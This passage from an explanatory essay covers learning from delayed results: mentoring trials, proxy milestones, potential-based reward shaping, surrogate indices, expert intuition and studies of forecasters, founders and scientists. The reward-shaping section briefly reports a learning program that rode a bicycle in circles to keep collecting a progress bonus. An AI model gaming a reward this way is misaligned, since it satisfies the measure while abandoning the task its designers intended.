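At four months, the women with mentors earned about 60% more than the control group, but by twelve months the gain had disappeared. Only the differences at four and seven months were statistically significant.

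The extra profit came mostly from cheaper supplies. Women with mentors were 19 percentage points more likely to change suppliers, and their profit margins rose, although they didn't charge more for their main product. Switching was common in Dandora, where 62% of the control group changed suppliers during the same period. A tip about a good supplier therefore soon went out of date, and a woman needed her mentor for the next one. J-PAL reports that mentors helped with current problems more than with new ones that came up later.

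Brooks and colleagues argue that the gain faded because the meetings stopped. After a year, 45% of the pairs were still meeting, and the women in them earned 55% more than those whose meetings had ended. Nearly 70% of the women who had stopped said their mentor had ended the meetings, and changes in a woman's profit did not predict whether she would continue.

This part of the evidence is weaker, because the researchers did not randomly choose which pairs continued. The women who stopped meeting earned about 1,340 shillings a week, roughly a quarter less than the control group. If they had only lost the benefit, they should have earned about as much as that group. The two groups of women had probably come to differ in other ways, although their profits had been nearly the same before the trial.

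Random assignment rules out selection as an explanation for the average gain. Gifts and loans of money don't explain it either, because only 2% of the women received any from their mentors. But a mentor who names a cheap supplier gives a woman access to lower prices, and she can profit from that without getting better at finding suppliers. If the mentors had taught a lasting skill, some of the gain should have remained after a year, but the trial found none. The mentoring lasted only a month, though, while a doctoral student usually has years to learn her supervisor's standard. The Kenyan women could also see their profits every week, so the trial doesn't show whether a mentor can substitute for results that take years to arrive.

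### When the mentor is wrong

Mentors can misjudge how much a detail matters and pass the error on to learners. One of the laboratories in Collins's study gave others the equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes, and also the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this impossibly difficult, and Collins estimates that cooperating with others could have saved it about six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly into shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well.

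The standard did no harm to the laboratories that ignored it. A laboratory that had managed to machine precise electrodes would have had a working laser and no reason to suspect that the precision was unnecessary, so it would probably have given others the same advice.

Mistakes last much longer when results take years. Suppose a supervisor believes that fashionable problems succeed 60% of the time, when the true rate is 30%. His student trusts him as much as she would trust the results of 50 finished projects. During her own career she sees ten fashionable projects finish, and three succeed. Her estimate becomes:

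(50 × 60% + 10 × 30%) ÷ 60 = 55%

She passes this figure on to her own students. If every generation trusts its teachers to the same degree and sees ten more projects, the fourth generation will still believe that fashionable problems succeed about 45% of the time. At thirty years per generation, that is 120 years later. Each student would have been right to trust her supervisor this much if he had learned his figure from 50 projects, but he had inherited it, and she mistakenly treated it as experience.

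A supervisor who rejects every unfashionable proposal also prevents the results that would correct his judgment, because neither he nor his students will see how those projects would have turned out. Asking other professors won't help a student much if they all trained under the same person, because they may all be repeating one opinion. She would learn more from someone who had worked on unfashionable problems and seen the results, just as the laser builders needed help from someone who had built a laser.

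Most of the evidence on mentoring in science can't reveal a mistake that a whole field shares, because it relies on citations and prizes. Other scientists decide who receives these, and they may have learned the same standard from the same teachers, so a student could win the field's highest honours by learning a mistaken standard well.

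## Milestones that stand in for distant results

People judge scientists by citations and prizes, which arrive long before anyone knows how much the work will matter. These are proxy milestones, early results that stand in for a distant one. The doctoral student's successful pilots and accepted papers are proxy milestones too. She could use them to judge years early whether she is doing well, but she could also learn to collect them at the expense of her dissertation.

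### Predicting a result and improving it

A milestone may predict a result without contributing to it. Award committees notice talent, so students who win travel awards may write better dissertations than others. But a student who won an award through a clerical error would not write any better as a result.

A milestone may also be a step toward the result without predicting it. The student has to register a title before she can submit her dissertation. Nearly everyone registers one, including students whose dissertations later fail, so she learns almost nothing about her chances by registering hers.

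For her to learn from a milestone, improving it must also improve the result. More reliable measurements have this effect because her conclusions depend on them. If a milestone lacks this effect, she will repeat whatever raised it and her dissertations will get no better.

Doctors once mistakenly used a reduction in extra heartbeats as a stand-in for survival. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, so many doctors prescribed them in the hope of saving lives. In the late 1980s, researchers in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) randomly gave either a drug or a placebo to patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. More patients died on the drugs than on the placebo, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial early.

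A doctor who learned only from heart monitors would have kept prescribing the drugs, growing more confident with each improved reading. The extra beats did predict death, but suppressing them with these drugs did not prevent it. A treatment that healed the damaged heart might have reduced both the extra beats and the risk of death. A milestone can therefore be reliable for judging one change and misleading for another, depending on how each change improves it.

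### A bonus that leaves the best plan unchanged

Programmers often give a learning program extra rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. These rewards can teach the wrong behavior. One program that got a bonus for riding a bicycle toward a goal learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus again and again.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every situation a number called its potential, Φ, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. The bonus for moving from one situation to the next is:

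bonus = γ·Φ(next) − Φ(present)

Suppose the student gets 10 points for finishing a paper, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so points count for 0.9 times as much with each month she has to wait. This month she can submit a draft to her supervisor. Next month she can either finish the paper or withdraw the draft and start again. Submitting and then finishing is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, while submitting and withdrawing drafts forever is worth nothing.

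To encourage her, the supervisor adds 4.5 points for every draft. Submitting a draft and then finishing is now worth 4.5 + 9 = 13.5 points. But submitting a new draft every second month forever is worth 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9²), or about 23.7 points, so her best plan is never to finish.

A shaped bonus can give her the same 4.5 points for a draft without this effect. Let the potential be 5 while the supervisor has a draft and 0 otherwise. Submitting a draft then earns her 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 points. If she withdraws it a month later, she loses 5 points, which were worth 4.5 when she submitted, so submitting and withdrawing a draft earns her nothing overall. If she finishes the paper instead, she also loses 5 points, which leaves her 5 of the 10 points for finishing. Her total is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, the same as with no bonus.

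| | Submit, then finish | Submit and withdraw forever |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 9 | 0 |
| 4.5 points per draft | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Shaped bonus | 9 | 0 |

The bonuses cancel on any route, because the learner gains a situation's potential on arriving and gives it back on leaving. Only the starting point's potential remains, and it can't change which plan is best because it is the same for every plan. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, any other kind of added bonus may make a worse plan look best.

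If the potential of each situation equals its true value, the student doesn't have to look ahead. In the example, the true values are 9 before she submits a draft and 10 afterwards. With the bonus included, submitting and finishing each earn 0 points, while withdrawing a draft earns 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9. The reward plus the bonus is now the prediction error of the temporal-difference rule.

A potential can also be wrong. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner who gets shaped bonuses makes the same updates as one who gets none but starts with value estimates based on the potential. A shaped milestone therefore works like a mentor's opinion that the student adopts at the start. A wrong opinion doesn't change which plan is best, but the student may never see enough final results to find that plan.

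### Computed feedback for human planners

Scientific American reported on a research team that used this theory to help people choose tasks with distant rewards. In the team's first experiment, 186 people planned flights between six cities, and each flight showed a profit or loss. People often missed the best route because it passed through a large loss. The median result per round was a loss of 18.75 points without help and a gain of 5 points with shaped bonuses based on each city's true value. Bonuses based on rough estimates of the values helped less. A bonus that rewarded moving toward the most profitable city but did not follow the formula didn't help at all.

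The team then gave people a to-do list of five writing assignments and offered $20 for finishing all five by a deadline. Some people also got points computed to show how much closer each assignment would bring them to the money. Of these people, 85% finished all five, compared with 56% of people who got no points or the same number for every assignment. The points worked mainly by getting people to start, since nearly everyone who finished the first assignment finished the rest.

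In another experiment, the list included two equally hard projects, one worth $20 and the other worth $1. Only 11% of people with computed points spent any time on the $1 project, compared with 33% of people without points and 42% of people whose points depended on a task's length. Points based on length had, if anything, drawn people toward the $1 project. But the computed points did not clearly increase the number of people who finished the $20 project.

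These experiments show that good points change what people do, but not that people became better at judging tasks for themselves. The researchers also knew what every task was worth, because they had set the payments. *Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning* (Consul, 2021) reports a method that can compute points for lists of 576 tasks, but a student can't learn from a faster calculation how much a pilot study is worth.

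Some of the same researchers later tried to teach planning. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) had people move a spider through a web in three steps and collect the money at each stop. The amounts were hidden, and people paid $1 to reveal each one. The first stop could bring a gain or loss of at most $4, and the last up to $48, so the best strategy was to reveal the possible last stops first and, on finding a $48 gain, to move there without revealing any more.

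A computer tutor calculated the value of every possible click, given what the person knew so far. After a poor click, it showed which click would have been better and made the person wait, longer for worse mistakes. Other people got feedback only on their first move, which the computer compared with the best move given all the hidden amounts. That feedback could penalise a sensible decision that turned out badly through bad luck, as a failed dissertation can.

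After ten practice rounds, everyone played without feedback. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 100 is the best possible strategy, people trained by the tutor scored 94, those who had practised without feedback scored 77, and those who had received feedback on their moves scored 74. The tutor-trained group looked at an ending first in 98% of rounds, compared with about 65% in the other groups.

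Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. On a five-step flight problem a day later, the tutor's pupils scored 81 and the other groups scored 58 and 49. When people had to plan a cheap road trip with a search engine, the tutor's pupils scored 52 and people who had practised without feedback scored 44. The tutor's pupils also scored higher than people who had received feedback on their moves, but the difference was not statistically significant. People also kept using the strategy in a new setting where it had no particular advantage, which suggests they had learned a habit without learning when to use it.

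The tutor shows that people can learn a far-sighted strategy from ten short exercises if they are graded on their decisions rather than on results that depend on luck. It could grade decisions because the researchers had written the rules of the game and could calculate the exact value of each click. Nobody can calculate the exact value of choosing a particular research problem, so people have to estimate the value of a real milestone from the results of earlier projects.

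### Predicting nine years of employment from eighteen months

Economists have tested how well early results can replace late ones. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) studied a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work in the late 1980s. Organisers in Riverside county randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

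The researchers asked how soon they could have known this. Using data on 13,725 people from three other counties, they built a formula that predicts employment over the full nine years from employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first months. They applied the formula to the early records from Riverside. Each person's prediction is called the surrogate index, and the difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated effect of the programme.

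| Quarters of data | Effect on employment so far (points) | Nine-year effect predicted by the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters (eighteen months), the index was close to the true effect. Someone who assumed that the early effect would last would have estimated nearly twice the true effect, because the programme's benefit faded. The index was also more precise than the nine-year results. Its standard error was 35% smaller, so an experiment using the index would need fewer than half as many people to reach the same precision.

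The method depends on three assumptions. The two groups must be comparable at the start, which random assignment ensures. The early measures must capture the programme's whole effect on the result. These measures must also predict the result in the same way in Riverside as in the other counties.

Athey and colleagues had the final results, so they could test the last two assumptions. With one quarter of data, the early measures missed 5.2 points of the programme's effect. With six quarters, they missed 0.4 points. The counties did differ, however, with people in Riverside working about one percentage point less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early record. This did little harm because an error that is the same for everyone cancels when the two groups are compared, just as uniform overconfidence does not change how a researcher ranks her problems.

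Without the assumption that six quarters capture the whole effect, the early data alone are consistent with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. The case also favoured the method, because early employment is similar in kind to later employment and the nine-year average includes the first six quarters. In nine long trials from development economics, the method underestimated long-run effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, possibly because the early measures missed some of the ways the programmes worked. A World Bank blog warns against using Mexican employment records to predict the long-run effects of a training programme in Guatemala.

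The formula also required results that took nine years to arrive, so the index speeds up learning only for people who run later programmes of a similar kind.

### Grant scores and early citations

A grant score is a milestone that scientists get before the research begins. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) compared the scores of more than 130,000 projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with what the projects produced. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. This held after they controlled for each scientist's publications, earlier grants and institution, so reviewers seem to have noticed something in the proposals beyond the applicants' reputations. According to Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, a ten-point drop in score also went with a 14% lower chance of a patent.

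Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data. Among the 102,740 projects with scores in the best 20%, where reviewers' choices are hardest, the scores explained less than 1% of the variation in productivity.

Both findings can be true. Projects with better scores did better on average, but projects with the same score had such different results that the score was a poor predictor for any one of them. Explaining 0.78% of the variation in results corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. If that figure is taken at face value, a student using such scores to compare two ways of writing proposals would need about 130 times as many proposals as she would with a perfect judge.

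That figure probably makes reviewers look worse than they are. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, point out that researchers can follow only funded projects, so the comparison leaves out most of the weak proposals. The few funded projects with poor scores were also atypical, because NIH officials had picked them for other reasons and applicants often fixed problems the reviewers had found. Lindner and Nakamura worked for the NIH office that runs the reviews, but that doesn't weaken their argument.

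Citations are also only a milestone, and early counts can undervalue novel work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) measured a paper's novelty by whether it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the most cited, but they took longer to get there and tended to appear in less prestigious journals. A student who judged her choice of problems by citations after three years would learn to avoid novel problems, including some of the best ones.

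### When people aim at the milestone

A milestone may stop predicting a distant result once people have a reason to influence the milestone. Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. If most advertisements are informative, people who click on one are more likely to buy the product. An advertiser can get more clicks with clickbait, but this attracts people who don't want the product, so clicks no longer predict purchases as they did before.

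Steven Kerr described the same problem in organisations in a 1975 essay, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples was universities that hope professors will teach well but reward them mainly for publishing. A young professor at such a university gets prompt feedback and interprets it correctly, but she learns from it to spend less time on her students. Kerr mostly gives illustrations rather than measurements, so his essay shows how this can happen but not how often.

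Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked financial executives what they would do if their company was about to miss its quarterly earnings target. Most said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance. Many would delay a new project even if this cost the company some long-term value. These are survey answers, not records of decisions, but executives have little reason to invent a habit that makes them look bad. Investors watch earnings because they are usually a guide to a company's prospects, but a company that meets its target by cutting research makes its earnings a worse guide.

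A student can do this to herself even without a reward. In the earlier example, pilot studies worked in 80% of the projects that would succeed and in 20% of those that would fail. If 30% of her projects succeed, 38% of her pilots work, and a project whose pilot works has a 63% chance of success. Suppose she begins to choose easier pilots, and 60% of them work, although her projects succeed no more often than before. Judging by the old relationship between pilots and projects, she would expect her success rate to rise from 30% to 42%. About 77 of the old pilots and 77 of the easier ones would be enough to show, by a scientist's standard, that her pilots now work more often, but this would not be evidence that her projects do.

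### When a milestone teaches the right lesson

The student should give herself credit for a milestone only to the extent that it raises her estimate of the final result. A second successful pilot for the same project earns no more credit if it adds no information. If she abandons a project whose pilot worked, she should subtract the credit she gave herself for the pilot, just as the shaped bonus subtracts the credit for a draft that is withdrawn.

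That estimate has to come from finished projects similar to the ones she plans to run. Checking whether a milestone predicts results is fairly easy if someone has kept records. By the formula for comparing success rates, about nine finished projects whose pilots worked and nine whose pilots failed would be enough to show that pilots like hers predict success. She could find these in a department's archive in an afternoon. The records need to go back far enough to include slow successes, or she will learn from them to avoid novel work.

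Checking whether better pilots lead to better dissertations is much harder. If a new kind of pilot raised a student's success rate from 30% to 42%, it would take about 250 finished projects with each kind to show it. No student has that many, so she usually needs a causal argument instead. She can argue that a pilot that tests the riskiest step of a project can help her abandon bad projects early, but she has no similar argument for an easier pilot.

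She can also use several milestones that are hard to improve together with one shortcut. An easy pilot may produce a clean result, but it won't make an independent laboratory's replication succeed or persuade a sceptical colleague to use her method. If her pilots get better while the other milestones stay the same, she has probably changed the pilots without improving the projects. This comparison won't reveal a fault that all her milestones share, such as a bias toward fashionable problems.

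## How well people learn when results come late

A long record of success is weak evidence of learning. A professor who has chosen research problems well for thirty years may have been good at it from the start, or one early stroke of luck may have brought her better students and more money. Comparing the same people at different points in their careers is more informative, as are experiments in which everyone faces the same problem.

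### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between kind and wicked learning environments. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), a post on the teaching blog Learning Spy, repeats his example of a meteorologist, who knows how weather systems develop, has current information for her forecasts, and knows by the next day whether it rained.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) retells one of Hogarth's examples of a wicked environment. An early twentieth-century doctor often had a hunch that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease, and each new case made him more confident in his intuition.

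Hogarth and two colleagues later defined the terms by how closely the setting where people learn matches the setting where they use what they have learned. In a kind environment, the match is close. A professor on a grants committee is in a less kind one, because she sees only how funded projects turn out but has to judge every proposal, including kinds the committee always rejects.

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied experts whose intuition worked, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must contain cues that reliably indicate what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests showed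 it, although at first they couldn't explain how.

Someone who picks shares gets fast, accurate feedback, but it doesn't help her, because prices already reflect any public information she could use to predict them. Good research problems, by contrast, may have features in common, but a doctoral student choosing one may not see enough results to learn what they are.

Statistical analysis sometimes reveals patterns that people miss. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' predictions with those of a formula or other mechanical method. The mechanical method was clearly better in 63 studies, the professionals were better in 8, and the rest showed no real difference. People have trouble noticing weak cues and using them consistently. A university with good records might therefore learn something about how to choose research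 problems, even if none of its professors has learned it from experience.

Even accurate feedback doesn't always change an intuition. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's statistics showed that his unit's assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

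### Ordering beer with a delay

In the beer distribution game, four players manage a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and brewery. Each week they fill the orders they have received and decide how much to order from the next player up the chain, who needs several weeks to deliver. Each week, a case in stock costs a player 50 cents and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. The players can't discuss their plans.

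In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987; published as a journal article in 1989), Sterman analysed eleven games in which 44 players, including students and senior executives, worked in teams to supply beer to customers. Customers bought four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. When stocks ran out, everyone ordered more, and the breweries' orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. Far too much beer then arrived. The teams' costs averaged ten times what a simple ordering rule could have achieved with the same information.

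The players paid too little attention to beer they had ordered but not yet received. According to the rule that best described their orders, they accounted for only about a third of it on average. Sterman compares them to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

The mistake grows with the delay. Suppose a manager is ten cases short and each week orders two-thirds of what she thinks she still needs. The table shows how much she will have ordered by the time the first delivery arrives.

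| Delivery time | Counts all the beer on order | Counts a third of it | Ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 3 weeks | 9.6 | 15.9 | 20 |
| 6 weeks | 10.0 | 23.4 | 40 |

With a one-week delay, it doesn't matter whether a manager counts the beer on order. With a six-week delay, she orders four times what she needs if she ignores it, but still orders the right amount if she counts all of it.

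A few players did count all the beer they had ordered but not yet received. One of them, who ran a brewery, placed orders that varied less than the customer's. On another team, the player running the brewery ignored undelivered beer and raised weekly orders from 4 cases to 50 when the customer's orders rose from 4 to 20.

After the game, Sterman asked the players to draw what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a steep rise to between 12 and 40 cases a week, then a fall. They blamed their losses on this imagined demand, and many said that better forecasts would have helped. Forecasts probably would have helped less than the players thought. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told all the players in advance how likely each level of demand was, and orders still became more erratic further up the chain.

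A player who blames the customers will practise forecasting and keep ordering too much. But the people in Sterman's study played only one game of about 36 simulated weeks, so their results show how beginners play but not how quickly they would improve with practice. Sterman also didn't vary the delay, so it isn't clear how much of the tenfold cost came from the delay rather than from other difficulties, such as the ban on talking.

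In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (1989), Diehl varied the length of the delay. People tried to keep a stock at a target level, but their actions also changed the disturbance they were trying to correct. They did worse when this side effect was stronger, but Diehl found no effect of the length of the delay. In a later study with Sterman, *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995), both stronger side effects and longer delays made performance worse. The evidence that side effects harm performance is therefore more consistent than the evidence about delay.

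### Delay and the choice of strategy

Delay can also lead people to choose the wrong strategy. Suppose one strategy earns a company $2 million a month from the start. Another loses $1 million a month for a year and then earns $5 million a month. After six months the first has earned $12 million and the second has lost $6 million, so a manager who tries each for that long will choose the first. But the second catches up after two years, and after three years it has earned $108 million and the first only $72 million.

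*Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* reports two experiments with a simulated service company. When the company had several workable strategies, longer delays led people to choose those with quick returns, even when others were better. Both experienced managers and members of the general public did this.

Delay and uncertainty also made people more likely to keep the strategy they had started with. Managers were more confident in their initial beliefs than the public was, so they did worse when the simulated company didn't work the way their experience had led them to expect. The study also found that delay and uncertainty can make people's strategies more alike when they begin with similar beliefs, so a new manager can't assume that a strategy works just because everyone in her industry uses it.

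### Superstitious learning

The simulated organisations described earlier learned superstitiously when they credited too many of the moves before a success. Levitt and March (1988) used "superstitious learning" more broadly, for any case in which people in an organisation are convinced they have learned something but misunderstand how their actions affect results. This is especially likely when results depend little on what anyone does. During a boom, almost every company in an industry grows, so almost every chief executive can conclude that her strategy works.

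When a decision's benefits come before its harms, people can learn the wrong lesson from it. Repenning and Sterman (2002) described managers who press workers for more output. Suppose a factory's workers each spend 40 hours a week on production and 10 on maintenance. Under pressure they move 5 hours from maintenance to production, and output rises by 12.5% that week. Months later the machines begin to break down and output falls. The manager remembers that pressure worked last time, decides that the workers have become lazy again, and presses harder. Like the typhoid doctor, she is causing the problem she thinks she has detected, because her pressure leads workers to cut maintenance.

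She could find out by keeping maintenance at 10 hours on half the machines for a year. But she has no reason to try this while she thinks she already knows why output fell.

### Learning from one event or none

Organisations also have to learn from events that almost never happen, such as plane crashes. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, describe how an organisation can study a single event closely, by recording how people made decisions as well as how those decisions turned out, and by asking people with different interests to interpret the event. It can also study events that nearly happened and events it only imagines.

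Counting near misses can show much sooner whether a new procedure reduces accidents. Suppose an airline averages one collision every 50 years and 100 near misses for every collision, or two near misses a year. If a new procedure halves both rates, showing this from near misses would take about 24 years with the old procedure and 24 with the new one, according to a formula for comparing rates similar to the one for success rates. Showing it from collisions would take about 2,350 years with each. If 24 such airlines pooled their near-miss reports, they would need only about one year with each procedure.

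March and his colleagues point out that people can interpret a near miss between two planes as evidence that the system is dangerous, because the planes nearly collided, or that it is safe, because the pilots avoided the collision. People who discuss an event at length may also come to agree on the wrong explanation. So although studying a few cases in detail is a good way to find possible explanations, an organisation still has to test them on other cases.

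Klein's premortem is a practical way to learn from an imagined failure. Before a project starts, team members imagine that it has failed disastrously, and each takes two minutes to write down why. Kahneman and Klein recommend it because people can think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain. A longer list of criticisms isn't evidence that the team makes better decisions, but a student could use the list to decide what her first pilot study should test.

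### Forecasters

Forecasters are easier to assess than scientists or managers, because a researcher can give them all the same questions and count the correct answers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this in a long study of political and economic experts, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. In Kahneman and Klein's summary, highly educated and experienced experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained people who read newspapers. Among the experts, years of experience made little difference, and the better-known ones were, if anything, less accurate.

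If you look only at successful forecasters, some will seem skilled. If 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about eleven of them will get at least nine right. Journalists may then ask those eleven for more forecasts, and their reputation will seem to confirm their skill. Tetlock avoided this problem by recording everyone's forecasts in advance.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) checked forecasts about slow-changing things that people had made in 1988 and 1997, for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. These results suggest that Kahneman and Klein went too far when they concluded that long-term political forecasting is impossible because history is too complex.

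The specialists could have had this advantage without learning from earlier forecasts. Someone who knows which countries have enriched uranium and hostile neighbours can work out which are likely to build a bomb. Hardly anyone could have gained the advantage by learning from outcomes, since a career is too short for someone to make a 25-year forecast, see the result, and improve enough to make a better one.

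People can learn to forecast over shorter periods. In a tournament that Tetlock and his colleagues later ran for the US intelligence agencies, most questions had answers within a year. People randomly assigned to a short course on reasoning with probabilities made more accurate forecasts than those who hadn't taken it. The course taught general habits that would also be useful for longer forecasts, such as starting from how often similar events have happened. But the tournament couldn't show how much these habits would help with forecasts decades ahead.

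### Founders

Venture capitalists like to invest in people who have already built a successful company. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) studied founders backed by venture capital and counted a company as a success if it went public. Founders who had succeeded before were much more likely than first-time founders to succeed with their next company. Those who had failed before did about as well as first-time founders.

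This pattern could arise even if no founder learned anything. Suppose half of all founders have a 30% chance of success with every company and the other half have a 10% chance. First-time founders will succeed 20% of the time. Three-quarters of those who succeed belong to the better half, so as a group they have a 25% chance with their next company. Those who failed have a 19% chance, almost the same as first-time founders.

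Reputation could widen the difference. Gompers and colleagues suggest that suppliers, customers and employees are more willing to commit to a founder they believe is skilled, and that their support makes her more likely to succeed even if they are wrong about her. They also found that founders who had entered an industry at a good time once were more likely to do so again. This looks like skill at timing, but the founders may have had it before they started their first company.

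*Serial Entrepreneurship: Learning by Doing?* (Lafontaine and Shaw, 2016) comes closer to isolating learning. It uses records of small retail businesses in Texas, most of which belonged to people who never opened another. Businesses lasted longer if their owners had run one before. This was still true when the researchers compared businesses with the same owner, so lasting differences in talent between owners can't explain it.

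Comparing one owner's businesses can still mislead if she keeps opening shops until one lasts. Suppose every shop has a 30% chance of lasting, and owners open a second only if the first fails. Among people who have opened two shops, none of the first shops lasted and 30% of the second ones did, even though nobody learned anything. This is less of a problem because some owners run several shops at once. Lafontaine and Shaw's result is still the best evidence here that founders learn from experience.

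It also makes sense that shopkeepers would learn more than founders of technology companies. A shopkeeper sees every day what sells and every month whether she can pay the rent. She will probably face the same suppliers, landlords and taxes in her second shop. A technology founder may wait years to find out whether her first product has a market, and her second company may sell something quite different.

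### Chief executives

*Experience Matters?* (Hamori and Koyuncu, 2015) found that large American companies performed worse under chief executives who had already held that job at another company than under first-time chief executives. If running a large company teaches people how to do it, the experienced chief executives should have done better.

The executives may have applied what they learned in one company to another where it was no longer true, as the experienced managers did in the simulated service company. But the result could also come from how boards choose executives, since a board may look for an experienced outsider when the company is in trouble and promote one of its own managers when things are going well. Comparing companies with similar earlier results helps only if those results show how serious the trouble is, and the board may know about problems that haven't yet affected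 profits.

Haleblian and Finkelstein (1999) found that companies' results from acquisitions first got worse with experience and then improved. Acquisitions also did better when the target resembled companies the buyer had bought before. A plausible explanation is that managers apply the lessons of their first one or two acquisitions too widely, and only later learn where those lessons hold. Companies that made many acquisitions may also have been better at it from the start, which could account for part of the later improvement.

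Kahneman and Klein note that business books celebrate leaders who followed a gut feeling and succeeded, but that many of these successes owe more to luck than to genius. Readers of such books learn nothing about the leaders who followed a similar feeling and failed.

### Scientists

Most scientists publish many more papers than executives run companies, so researchers can check whether a scientist's work improves over time. *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) found that the paper with the most citations ten years after publication was equally likely to be any paper in a scientist's career. Scientists tend to publish their most-cited paper fairly early, but only because they publish more papers then.

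If scientists became much better at choosing problems, their best papers should be among their later ones. If each paper in the second half of a scientist's output were twice as likely to be the best as each paper in the first half, two-thirds of scientists would have their best paper in the second half. A study of thousands of careers would easily detect that.

Sinatra and colleagues described the pattern with a model in which a paper's impact is the product of luck, which changes with every paper, and a number called Q, which differs between scientists but stays the same throughout a career. Scientists with a high Q repeatedly publish papers that others cite. Q may reflect skill, but it may also reflect working in a famous laboratory or a popular field, because both bring citations year after year.

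This is the strongest evidence against the idea that scientists keep getting better at choosing problems, but they could improve without their later papers having more impact. A supervisor usually helps a student choose the problems for her first papers. If her later papers, on problems she chose herself, have as much impact, she may have learned to choose about as well as her supervisor. Experienced scientists may also choose better problems but have less time for research, which could keep the impact of their papers from rising.

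Citations can also undervalue novel work, so they may hide some improvement. Liu and colleagues (2018) found that a scientist's most cited papers tend to come close together, in a "hot streak" that can begin at any time in a career. A streak could begin when a scientist finds a good problem and publishes several papers on it. Since streaks don't usually come late, they aren't evidence that scientists get better at finding such problems.

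### How much practice explains

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) combined the results of many studies of deliberate practice (structured activity designed to improve performance). Differences in practice explained about a quarter of the variation in performance in games, about a fifth in music and sport, and about one per cent in professions. Practice also mattered more in activities where people could predict what would happen next, as Kahneman and Klein would expect.

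The finding for professions is consistent with professionals improving through practice. Suppose every 1,000 hours of practice add 2 points to a person's score, and other differences between people have a standard deviation of 10 points. In a group where practice time has a standard deviation of 3,000 hours, practice explains 26% of the variation in scores. If the standard deviation is only 1,000 hours, practice explains 4%. In both groups, someone who practises for 10,000 hours gains 20 points. Professionals in the same job may have had similar amounts of training, which would make practice look unimportant.

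K. Anders Ericsson, the psychologist whose research made deliberate practice famous, objected that many of the studies had not measured deliberate practice, a term he reserved for exercises that a teacher designs for a particular student, with immediate feedback and chances to repeat them. People also had to remember how much they had practised over many years, and errors in their estimates make practice seem less important than it is. The few studies of professions covered very different jobs.

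Ericsson's objection would make practice more important for skills that people can repeat with immediate feedback. It gives less reason to expect practice to help people choose five-year projects, because almost nobody has had what he would call deliberate practice at choosing them. A supervisor could provide some by giving a student twenty old proposals from the department's archive and asking her to predict which had succeeded. The student could finish in a week and learn the results immediately, but the exercise would be useful only if the old proposals resembled those she would have to judge.

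### Which parts of the work people learn

People can be experts at one part of their job and poor at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A financial analyst may be able to judge whether a company's products will sell, but not whether its shares are cheap.

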